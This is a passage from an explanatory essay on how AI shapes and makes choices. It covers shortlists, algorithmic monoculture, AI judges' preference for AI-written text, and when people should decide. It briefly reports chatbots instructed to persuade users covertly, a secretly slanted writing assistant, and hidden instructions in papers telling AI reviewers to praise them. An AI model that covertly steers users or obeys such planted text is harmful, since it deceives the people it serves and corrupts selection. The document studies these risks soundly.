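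Asking again may not help if the gap comes from the model, since the same model writes the new options. A second system helps if it leans in a different direction. If two directors both want 9, both will propose 8. If one wants 9 and the other wants 1, each can gain by proposing something slightly closer to 5 than the other, until both propose 5. Romer and Rosenthal left open how far competition between proposers would reduce their power in general. Two language models may be more like the directors who both want 9, because models from different companies often produce similar ideas.

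Rejecting every option works only if the user can accept the fallback. A team that must submit a plan tomorrow and has none of its own is like voters whose school gets no money if they vote no.

### Experiments with slanted suggestions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether suggested text can change what people think. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue for one side. It ran on GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's.

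People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as those who wrote alone. Their opinions also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Few noticed the slant, and even among people who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

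Participants could ignore a suggestion or request another, and they wrote 63% of their sentences without any help. The assistant still influenced them, partly because each new suggestion had the same slant. Haste explains only some of the effect, since people who spent four to six minutes on the post were influenced too. The survey came soon after the writing, so it doesn't show whether the change in opinion lasted.

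Newer research suggests that warning people about an AI's bias does little to protect them. In a 2026 follow-up to this experiment, reported by Scientific American, people again moved towards the position of a biased AI. The researchers told some participants about the bias beforehand and others afterwards, but "nothing helped", according to Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tests choice more directly, through shopping. In the study, 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book from a large catalogue using either a search engine or one of five leading chatbots. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that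 really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, listed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

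The order of the list had little effect, while the way the chatbot talked about the books had a large one. A company that worries only about which idea its AI puts first may therefore overlook the influence of how the AI talks about the ideas. The warning and labels lowered the figure by less than six percentage points, which could be due to chance.

These results come from chatbots instructed to sell, so they show what AI can do rather than what it does by default. The stakes were also low, since only about a third of participants kept their book when the researchers offered them $1 instead. People who had used a persuasive chatbot kept theirs about as often as the others, so the persuasion may not have led them to books they liked less. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept them fell by about five percentage points.

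Hiring decisions matter more, and people often make them from a list that AI has already annotated. In one survey, 80% of organisations that used AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). To see what that review achieves, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose three of five job candidates (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025). Four candidates, two white and two non-white, were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable.

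Without recommendations, people favoured white and non-white candidates about equally. When a simulated AI recommended only one group for a high-status job, people favoured that group about 90% of the time. When its bias was milder, their choices matched its recommendations closely. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor were affected by some of them.

Participants had only four minutes to decide and little reason to overrule the AI, because the four main candidates were so similar. They might have resisted more if the AI had recommended someone plainly worse. But options are often close in quality once screening has removed the weak ones.

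### How long should the list be?

A longer list gives an AI less room to steer the decision by leaving options out, but it takes longer to read. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) analyses this as a trade-off in which users can spend time either explaining what they want or reading a longer list.

Suppose a shoe buyer cares about price, style and heel height, and each has three levels. If the buyer states no preferences, an assistant must list 27 shoes to cover every combination. If the buyer states a price range, nine are enough, and if the buyer also states a style, three are. Stating even one preference can therefore save the buyer a lot of reading.

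The best list length depends on how the two efforts compare. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, products have 15 features and the best list has 15 items, although the growth rate they give for it implies closer to ten. Both are far smaller than the number of possible products, because the user needs only a close match. For an assistant tuned to make the best use of the user's message, the best approach under the theory is to rely almost entirely on whichever kind of effort is easier.

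This theory assumes that users know what they want, that they pick the best item on the list, and that the assistant shares their goal. It therefore applies better to buying headphones than to choosing a strategy, where people may discover what they want by reading the options.

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models an assistant that accurately picks a buyer's two best products, yet leaves some buyers worse off than they would be without it. Suppose a shop sells a shoe worth $100 to a buyer for $60, and a basic one worth $40 for $30. The buyer takes the better shoe and gains $40. An assistant then shows the better shoe, now at $58, beside a middling one worth $80 that costs $45. The better shoe is still the best choice, with a gain of $42. But it costs $13 more than the middling shoe for only $20 of extra value, so the price difference stands out.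 A buyer who gives price too much weight may switch to the middling shoe and gain only $35.

Guo and colleagues' result is theoretical, and buyers as a group can still gain in their model. They also cite a field experiment by Long and colleagues (2025), in which longer lists of recommendations could reduce purchases, partly by discouraging people from starting to search. So a company can't fix a poor shortlist just by lengthening it, and also has to consider which options appear side by side.

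### Ways to take back control

The agenda-setter model suggests a strong reason for people to write their own options first. If the head of the company brings a workable plan for a budget of 4, the fallback rises from 2 to 4, and the director can get no more than 6 approved, even if nobody adopts the head's plan.

Researchers have tested part of this practice. In the experiment on health claims, people who wrote first had ideas less like the AI's, partly because of how the experiment was designed. But people who answer first can still be influenced. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of a biased AI. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about 33% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show whether they would have followed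 the AI more often if they hadn't answered first.

Stating criteria before seeing the list should help for a similar reason. Someone who writes criteria afterwards may only describe what they liked about the AI's favourite. Aghion and Tirole argue, from experience rather than a test, that company directors and outside thesis examiners who get involved only when the documents arrive usually have to approve them. Wilson and colleagues tried a different kind of preparation, a test of unconscious associations between race and status. People who took it before choosing seemed to select candidates who defied the stereotype about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

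A user can also ask what the AI left out. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, built a version of this into a tool for making shortlists. The AI suggested criteria for ranking the options, and some users also saw a short critique of each criterion, covering its risks, biases and alternatives. In this study of only 24 people, the critiques could prompt more critical thinking, depending partly on how urgent and important the task was, but that doesn't show that they led to better shortlists. An AI that critiques its own suggestions may also miss the same things again.

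Reading some of the rejected options is a more independent check. Suppose an AI discards 180 of 200 ideas and a manager reads 20 of the discarded ones at random, which takes 100 minutes at five minutes each. If 18 of the 180 were good, the manager has about an 89% chance of finding at least one and learning that the screen is too harsh. If the AI discarded a single outstanding idea, the manager has an 11% chance of finding it. This check can't reveal ideas that the AI never generated.

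For those, the chooser needs another source. Pooling options from several companies' models can add variety, but a customer or colleague who hasn't seen the AI's list may be a better source than another model, particularly if they know something nobody has written down.

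## What can go wrong when selection is left to AI?

A person who chooses from an AI's list can still reject everything on it. That safeguard disappears when AI also makes the choice, as when an agent buys a product or a program turns away applicants whose letters nobody has read. AI selectors may all favour the same options, reward the writing instead of the idea, or misunderstand what the person wanted. Human selectors have these faults too, so a fault in AI justifies keeping people in charge only if people show it less.

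### Agents that pick what is popular

Because a language model favours likely words, it also tends to suggest likely choices. When asked to recommend a film to a stranger, it will name a box-office hit more often than an obscure drama. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when language-model agents choose on people's behalf.

In the second of two studies, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films from a catalogue of 150, and did the same with books and podcasts. Agents running on GPT-5-mini then chose from the same catalogues. A generic agent had no information about the person, while a personalised one had a 20-line summary of the person's ChatGPT conversations. The researchers counted less popular items as more distinctive. The table shows how the agents' choices differed from people's, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

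| Compared with people's own choices | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Spread across categories | +0.29 | no clear difference |
| Variety of content | +0.29 | −0.18 |

A difference of −2.20 means that, if both sets of scores followed bell curves with the same spread, the typical generic list would be less distinctive than about 99% of the lists people made. A user might not notice this, because the generic list was slightly more varied than their own. Personalised agents chose items that were less popular than the ones people chose, but also less varied.

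The effect was much smaller in the other study, where GPT-4o chose between pairs of Facebook pages that a user already followed. The generic agent's choices were 0.21 less distinctive than a random pick, and the personalised agent's were 0.08 less distinctive. Restricting the agent to things the person already liked may have limited the loss of distinctiveness, but the two studies also used different models and baselines.

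Popular choices can be good, and Matz and colleagues did not measure whether people would have enjoyed their agents' picks. A preference for the familiar may not harm a company that wants a safe product, but it is a problem for one that wants something its competitors lack. Leaving the final choice to people seems to avoid most of the effect. When ChatGPT only sorted the catalogue, people's choices were about as distinctive and varied as when the order was random.

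### Many firms with one selector

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture." The obvious danger is that they all make the same mistake. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can also make choices worse in normal conditions, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

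In one hiring model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank candidates with its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

Suppose three candidates are worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to either firm. A firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives a firm's average gain under the Mallows model, one of the paper's ranking models. In this model, the more pairs a ranking has in the wrong order, the less likely it is.

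| | The other firm uses its own evaluator | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own evaluator | $124,100 | $122,900 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | $127,700 | $123,600 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever the other firm does, but if both use it, each ends up with $123,600 instead of $124,100. Once the first firm has hired the top candidate, the second can only take the runner-up from the same list, while a fresh ranking would add new information and might correct mistakes in the first ranking.

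Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy that produces this trap. But the loss can be small. In this example, it is less than 0.5% and occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Above that range, both firms gain by sharing the algorithm.

Using models from different AI companies may not provide independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more correlated errors, even when different companies built them. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had nine models score job applicants, and the models' rankings had an average correlation of at least 0.91. The researchers had mixed strong candidates with moderate ones, which makes agreement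 easier, but firms using different models from this group would still have had nearly the same shortlist.

Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), that the danger is smaller than critics suppose. They start with the fear that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out everywhere. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job however the firms choose, a point *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) also makes. A candidate whom one firm ranks second can be the next firm's first choice. This reply depends on a fixed number of places. Companies that choose products have no such number to fill, so a shared judge could leave a good idea with no backer.

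Hedden and Raghavan also point out that one algorithm can combine many opinions. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an average of many independent estimates hired better people than firms that each used their own estimate. Firms that shared a single estimate did worst. Competition also helps, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates the shared algorithm misses. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that results can improve greatly when firms respond to one another instead of all interviewing the top scorers. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

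Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously the objection that a shared selector tries too few new things. Suppose the convertible shoe is the best idea available, but the first few models sell badly through bad luck. A selector that always picks whatever has the best record will stop choosing such shoes, so it will never correct the mistake. If one selector has a 30% chance of doing this, five independent ones have only about a 1 in 400 chance of all doing it. The real advantage of independent selectors is smaller, because each has less evidence and is more likely to be wrong.

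### A taste for AI writing

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave five language models pairs of descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would recommend. The table shows how often people and models chose the item GPT-4 had described.

| Items | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Products for sale | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
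| Films | 58% | 70% |

People preferred the AI descriptions less often than the models did, which suggests that the models weren't simply responding to better descriptions. The evidence on human preferences is weak, since only six research assistants judged each set. But it is consistent with the test of student product ideas, where GPT-4's rewriting barely changed people's intention to buy.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the same data to test whether each model prefers its own writing or all of them prefer AI writing in general. A model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from the text's general appeal and the model's general leaning towards AI text, a difference that could be due to chance. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. The results suggest that using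 a second company's model as judge won't protect human writers. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI describes brands and so has an interest in the answer, but the figures come from public data.

Other tests, including Epoch AI's, have found models favouring their own work, though the results vary a great deal by model. Żatuchin notes that in Jinming Yang and colleagues' study of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Some of the preference is justified, because strong models often answer questions with checkable solutions correctly.

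When employers use AI to screen applicants, the model can favor résumés it wrote itself. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés written by people before generative AI was common and had models write new versions. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés, so a 10% chance would become 12% to 16%. Telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or adding votes from smaller models, reduced this bias by 17% to 63%.

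Pagan and colleagues tested newer models in November 2026, in a market where every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of them also scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the judges saw only the letters, Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters scored 0.45 points above average, and letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, scored 0.53 below. When the judges also saw the candidate's CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. The gap between strong and moderate candidates was 2.25 points when the judges saw only CVs.

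In the worst combination of writing models, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letter. This harms applicants who can't pay for a better model. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased judge of letters alone, but adding the CV made it the least biased and DeepSeek V3.2 the most. Employers therefore need to test a judge with the same documents it will use in practice.

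### Order, length and sales talk

Many models also favour an option because of its place in the list. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), AI agents chose between pairs of software tools. When both listings were neutral, OpenAI's models and DeepSeek picked the first tool in 80% to 97% of trials, while Claude picked it in only 21%. Order mattered most when the listings gave the agent no other basis for choosing, so it is likely to matter more late in a selection, when the remaining options are close, than early on.

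A company can detect order bias by showing the model each pair of options in both orders. If the choice reverses, it depended on the order, and the company needs another way to decide between the two. For a long list, the company can randomise the order over several runs. Without such a check, sorting ideas by submission date could reward whoever submitted first.

Length is another known bias, and *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) lists it alongside position and self-preference. It probably doesn't explain all of the models' preference for AI writing. Laurito and colleagues found that AI abstracts were two to three times as long as human ones, so they told the models to match the human length. The models still preferred the AI versions.

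Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured in money how much sales talk sways AI shoppers. They gave the AIs two products that matched on price and quality, added a sentence of praise to one, and raised its price until the AI chose it only half the time. Six of the sentences each won at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. With the strongest sentence, an AI would be as likely to choose headphones at about $121 as an otherwise identical pair at $100.

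Following such a sentence can be reasonable, because a claim that 10,000 customers bought a product is informative. But one of the largest effects came from saying that nine in ten buyers keep a product instead of saying that one in ten returns it, which is the same fact. Most of the models tested were older ones, such as GPT-4o, so current agents may respond differently.

### Options written for the judge

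People who know how a judge scores will write for that judge. Suppose an inventor has a week to spend on an entry. Polishing it for one judge would raise that judge's score by three points and nobody else's, while improving the product would raise every judge's score by one point. If that judge decides alone, the inventor gains more by polishing. If the company averages the scores of five judges with different tastes, polishing raises the average by only 0.6 points, so improving the product is the better use of the week.

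That solution fails if the judges have similar preferences, because the same polish then appeals to all of them. Żatuchin cites research on AI search engines in which Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of the rules that predicted which web text they would favour. Five AI judges may therefore discourage this behaviour much less than five human judges would.

Employers can already learn less about applicants from the quality of their writing. A good cover letter used to be useful evidence about an applicant partly because it took effort, and AI has removed most of that effort. Pagan and colleagues cite evidence from Freelancer.com that widespread AI writing made applications less informative, and that employers hired high-ability workers 19% less often as a result. In another study they cite, giving AI to both sides of a job market increased the number of applications without producing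 better matches.

Some people try to manipulate the AI that makes the selection. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. Buecheler and colleagues describe research in which sellers could write web pages that made AI search assistants recommend their products over competitors'. When many sellers did this, the assistants recommended all of their products less often.

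Applicants tailored their writing to human judges long before AI, and students still study for whichever entrance exam their chosen universities accept. Hedden and Raghavan add that having many different judges doesn't remove the temptation to do this, since an applicant can pick one firm and write for it. The main difference with an AI judge is that it's easier to practise on, because anyone with access to the same model can test a hundred drafts before submitting one. A company can respond by asking for evidence that is still hard to fake, such as a working prototype of the shoe.

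### When the AI misreads the request

An AI can also choose badly because it has misunderstood the options. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models this in two steps. The AI first interprets the menu, and may overlook some options or add others that aren't there. It then picks the option it ranks highest from the menu as it understood it, and the person sees only that choice.

An AI can therefore agree with someone for the wrong reason. Suppose the head of a company ranks a convertible shoe first, a desk lamp second and a bottle strap third. The AI ranks the strap first, the shoe second and the lamp third, but the strap's description is so vague that the AI takes it for another lamp. Whenever the menu has two or more of these products, the AI makes the same choice as the head. Then somebody rewrites the description clearly, and the AI picks the strap whenever it is on the menu, which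 the head could not have predicted from their long record of agreement.

One test would have exposed the problem. If the company had offered the AI only the strap, it would have recommended a lamp. Kops and Tsakas prove that three conditions together make an AI's ranking fully identifiable from its choices:

- It must give different answers when offered different single options.
- Its choices between pairs must not go round in a circle.
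- If it chooses an option from both a small menu and a larger menu that contains it, it must also choose that option from every menu in between.

An AI that passes this test could still consistently mistake one option for another. The standard economic test of rationality is stricter and rules this out. If the AI ever chooses the shoe when the lamp is available, it must never choose the lamp when the shoe is available. An AI that passes the stricter test may still rank options differently from the person, but the person can see its ranking and compare it with their own.

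A full check is practical only when there are few options, because three options form seven possible menus and 20 form more than a million. The theory also assumes that an AI always makes the same choice from the same menu, but real models can change their answer when the options are reordered. Its results apply equally to a human adviser, who may misread a brief just as badly.

The personalised agents that Matz and colleagues tested captured people's tastes imperfectly. For people with unusual tastes, most agents made selections that were no more unusual than those they made for everyone else. Agents did better when they were given the person's earlier choices in the same category, such as films, but their selections also became narrower.

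### Lost practice and missing responsibility

People who stop choosing may become worse at it. There is little direct evidence on choosing among ideas, but some on related skills. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2025), Kumar and colleagues had 1,100 people do creative tasks, some with a language model and some without, then had everyone work unaided. AI improved people's work while they used it, but could leave them less creative afterwards than people who had worked without it. The experiments covered single sessions, so they don't show what happens over years.

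A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced an AI detection tool. The doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of patients before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the drop.

Losing a skill does little harm if nobody will need it again, but a company still needs people who can write the AI's criteria, notice when its choices get worse and take over if it fails. Practice doesn't guarantee good judgement, as the circus managers showed when they misjudged new acts. Managers could keep some practice by ranking a small sample of ideas each month before seeing the AI's choice. This would also show the company whether the managers or the AI choose better.

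When AI chooses among ideas, it is harder to hold anyone responsible for the choice. If software discards 180 of 200 ideas, the company that made it, the manager who switched it on and the executive who set its goal have each made part of the decision, but none of them compared the ideas. Adding a human reviewer may not help much, because reviewers often accept what an AI recommends.

Courts have begun to decide who is responsible to the people affected by an AI's choices. After more than 100 rejections, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applicants. In 2024 a US federal court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, so companies that make screening software may be liable as well as those that use it. Within a company, the person who authorised an AI to make choices is the natural one to answer for them. The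 company has to name that person before the AI is used, while they can still refuse the responsibility.

Human committees also make decisions that no member will defend, and members may not know their own reasons. With software, a company can at least repeat a choice with one detail changed, such as the applicant's name, and see whether the result changes. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a single shared algorithm could make discrimination easier to find, because outcomes follow directly from one ranking.

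### The people AI would replace

Some of these faults are worse in people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared people and models choosing from randomly ordered lists, and found little position bias in most of the models and more in the people. The agents that nearly always took the first tool had almost no other basis for choosing, so the two results are consistent.

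When comparing options, people also make mistakes that an AI could avoid. In the earlier shoe example, the buyer overreacted to a price difference and took the worse deal. Guo and colleagues also model an agent that chooses for the buyer, and it would have taken the better shoe. But their agent has exact information about what the buyer values, and sellers may raise prices once they know that an agent gives quality its full weight.

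Disagreement between human reviewers can affect more people than the AI biases do. Suppose two reviewers each choose the best 25 of 50 applications. If their scores have a correlation of 0.2, as in the research on social science grants, they will agree on about 14 of their choices. Changing the reviewer would then replace about 11 people, whereas the worst mismatch of writing models in Pagan and colleagues' test displaced about two. Grant proposals may be harder to tell apart than those job candidates were, so the true difference could be smaller.

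The AI bias may still be more serious for the people it affects. An applicant who is unlucky with one inconsistent reviewer may do better with the next, but if AI judges are biased against an applicant's writing, that applicant may be marked down everywhere. Human reviewers share some biases too. Hedden and Raghavan cite evidence that hiring managers overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, which puts the same applicants at a disadvantage in every interview.

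## Which division of roles suits which kind of work?

People and AI both choose badly in some conditions, so no single division of roles suits all of a company's work. Economists' models of who should make a decision help explain why a company should divide roles differently for an advert than for a factory.

### Forecasting an outcome and knowing its worth

In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb treat AI as a cheaper way of making predictions. In their model, someone chooses between a safe action, whose payoff is the same whatever happens, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the state of the world. They learn which state is likely from a prediction. "Judgment" means working out the risky action's payoff in each state, which takes effort.

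Suppose a company can launch the convertible shoe or do nothing. Next year students are equally likely to go out more or stay in more. In each case the launch is equally likely to gain or lose $100,000. The company doesn't know which until somebody thinks through things like the effect on its reputation and its other shoes. The table shows what it can expect to earn.

| | Nobody judges the payoffs | Somebody judges the payoffs |
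|---|---|---|
| No forecast | $0 | $25,000 |
| Perfect forecast | $0 | $50,000 |

The forecast alone is worth nothing here, because the company would know what students will do but not whether it wants to sell them the shoe. Judgement is worth twice as much with a forecast as without one. Agrawal and colleagues find that forecasts and judgement complement each other in this way as long as judgement is not too difficult.

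When there are many possible states, how much thinking people have to do depends on whether better prediction leads to automated decisions. A person with a good forecast only has to think about the state it points to, but before a system can decide alone, someone has to value every state. With 50 states and an hour's thought for each, that takes 50 hours. The work is worthwhile for software that will make thousands of similar decisions, but not for a decision that comes up once.

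### Why a better AI can lead to worse decisions

People may also put less effort into a decision when they share it with an AI. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, study this by adapting Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority. A company gives the final say over a project to an employee or to an AI. The employee must work to learn what the projects are worth, while the AI identifies the company's best project with a fixed probability, without effort. The one without the final say can still share its information, and if neither has any, the company does nothing.

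If the AI has the final say, the employee's findings matter only when the AI has no answer. The employee therefore does less, or, in the paper's words, is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel".

Suppose the best project earns the company $100,000 and the employee's favourite earns $90,000. The employee values the company's best project only a fifth as much as their own favourite. Without AI they would learn the projects' values 80% of the time, and the cost of their effort rises with its square. The paper's payoff equations then give these results:

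| How often the AI finds the best project | Employee learns the values, if the employee decides | Employee learns the values, if the AI decides | Company earns, if the employee decides | Company earns, if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 80% | $72,000 | $72,000 |
| 30% | 75% | 56% | $75,100 | $65,300 |
| 60% | 70% | 32% | $81,100 | $71,500 |
| 90% | 66% | 8% | $90,000 | $90,700 |

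An AI that is right 60% of the time adds about $9,000 as an adviser, but leaves the company slightly worse off than no AI if it has the final say. Only above about 89% should the company let it decide. (A simplified condition later in the paper has the ratio of the two effort levels upside down, so these figures don't use it.)

Athey and colleagues conclude that a company may do best with a worse AI than it could have. It might choose an "unreliable" AI to keep employees alert, or an "antagonistic" one, whose suggestions employees dislike so much that they work harder to find an alternative.

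The model covers only who has authority, so it leaves out simpler remedies, such as paying people for accurate choices. It also assumes the employee knows how reliable the AI is, which few users do. But its central prediction fits the behaviour of MIT Solve's evaluators, who looked less closely at entries when GPT-4 gave them reasons. The problem disappears when the company doesn't need anyone's effort, as with a thousand advertising headlines that nobody at the company was going to read.

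### What it costs to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the scarce input is people's capacity to check what AI has done. Their model compares two costs for every task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power grows. The cost of checking it is:

wage × delay before the result is clear ÷ experience

Checking a strategy that takes five years to show results costs about 900 times as much as checking an advert that takes two days, if the same expert checks both. Using an expert with twice the experience halves the cost if their pay is the same, but raises it if they charge more than twice as much.

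In Catalini and colleagues' reasoning, the five years are how long somebody remains liable for an undetected error, not how long the expert spends checking. This makes sense for an investor who has to answer for a fund, but the exact proportion is an assumption, not an estimate from data.

The two costs sort tasks into four zones:

| | People can afford to check the result | Checking costs too much |
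|---|---|---|
| AI does it more cheaply than a person | "Safe industrial" | "Runaway risk" |
| A person does it more cheaply | "Human artisan" | "Pure tacit" |

If AI can cheaply do 80 of a company's 100 tasks and its people can afford to check only 50, at least 30 will be in the "runaway risk zone", where AI can do the work cheaply but people can't afford to check it. The company may automate those tasks too, because it saves money immediately and the errors appear later. Using another AI to check the work makes checking look cheaper, but both AIs may miss the same errors.

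Catalini and colleagues argue that AI will acquire flexible judgement wherever somebody can measure the results. They disagree with a 2025 paper by Agrawal and others, which they describe as concluding that human judgement of this kind becomes more valuable as AI tools improve. They argue that people stay necessary because a manager who can judge one AI agent's work has no time to judge the work of a hundred.

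Employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already can't read everything their AI agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. These figures don't measure the quality of the unread work. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

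### What decides a case

A less accurate judge is the better choice when the more accurate one adds less value than its extra cost. Suppose a person has an accuracy of 0.6 and an AI 0.4. By the selection formula, using the person adds 0.2 × s × M(n) to the value of the choice. For 1,000 headlines whose values have a spread of $200, that is about $130, but having the person read them at $1 each costs $1,000. For five strategic plans with a spread of $20 million, it is over $4.6 million, and having the person study them thoroughly might cost $100,000 per plan. The AI should therefore choose among the headlines, and the person should choose among the plans.

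However, the company has to know those accuracies, and it can only measure them if results arrive quickly enough. If a judge is right 60% of the time, the company needs about 200 results to have an 80% chance of showing that the judge does better than a coin toss. An advertiser might collect that many within a week, but a company that launches two products a year would need about a century.

Slow results also make a choice harder to reverse in practice, because people have to notice that it was wrong before they can reverse it. The loss from a bad choice is roughly the daily loss times the days until someone notices, plus the cost of undoing it. An advert that wastes $50 a day for two days costs $100. A product that loses $5,000 a day for three months and then takes $200,000 to withdraw costs about $650,000.

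Finally, the company has to ask whose preferences define success. If it's the customers' preferences, whoever best predicts what they will like should choose, whether that is a person or an AI. If success means satisfying the decision-maker's own taste, an AI can only guess what that person would prefer.

The table applies these considerations to four cases.

| | Adverts tested live | Early product ideas | One-off strategy | An author's own novel |
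|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results are clear after | Days | Months or years | Years, if ever | A rereading |
| More accurate chooser | The live test | Unknown, but the company can find out | Unknown | The author |
| Cost of human judging, compared with the stakes | High | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Can the chooser undo it? | Yes | Until launch | Hardly | Until publication |
| Standard | Buyers' behaviour | Later sales | The company's long-term aims | The author's taste |

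### Adverts that a company can test live

AI can both write and select the adverts here. The winner depends on the test results, so a model's bias towards AI writing does little harm as long as lines written by people are also tested.

A live test needs a large audience, though. If 2.0% of viewers click on one headline and 2.4% on another, an advertiser needs to show each headline to about 21,000 viewers to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With 2,000 viewers a day, comparing one pair takes three weeks. A small firm may therefore be relying on the AI's guess while believing it is running a test.

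People still have to decide what the software should maximise. A headline that hints at a free shoe might get the most clicks and still lose money. People therefore have to set the value of a sale, a complaint and a returned shoe, which Agrawal and colleagues call judgement. They also have to rule out claims the company can't defend. After that, they probably only need to read a sample of the adverts each week.

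### A portfolio of early product ideas

Suppose a company has 300 ideas and money for ten prototypes. On present evidence, the best arrangement is for people to describe needs they have seen and for both people and AI to propose solutions. AI then removes the weakest ideas, as in the two-stage screens, and several people with different tastes choose from the rest.

INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Mine Better Innovation From the AI Gold Rush* suggests a similar division for software, in which novices generate ideas and prototypes with AI and experienced developers evaluate them. It describes a study of more than 31,000 Firefox add-ons between June 2021 and May 2023. After ChatGPT's launch, the number of new add-ons per category rose by 34%, while updates to old ones fell by 20%. New developers' add-ons had ratings comparable to those of experienced developers, but the new products were not necessarily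 more novel than existing ones.

They did not test that division, and the circus managers' poor forecasts suggest that experience alone is not enough to make someone a good evaluator. An experienced developer who still writes add-ons may be a better evaluator than one who now only manages.

Having ten places also lets the company check its AI by giving two of them to ideas the AI rejected. If ideas that pass the screen succeed 20% of the time and rejected ones 8%, the company would have about one fewer success every four rounds, but it would get results for ideas it would otherwise never have tried. A company with money for only one product has no place to spare for this check.

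### A one-off strategic commitment

Suppose the shoe company is deciding whether to build its own factory. It will make this decision once and wait years for a result. Even then, nobody will know how the company would have done without the factory. AI did well in the venture tournament, which is a reason to listen to its forecasts, but the tournament tested short-run predictions about gadgets described in a common format.

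The company can instead divide the decision into parts. AI can forecast wages, demand and the chance that a rival builds first. The board decides what those outcomes are worth to the company, including how much risk it will bear. Board members should write down their own options before they see the AI's, and should ask it for the strongest argument against the option they prefer. They should also read everything themselves, since there are only five options and millions of dollars are at stake.

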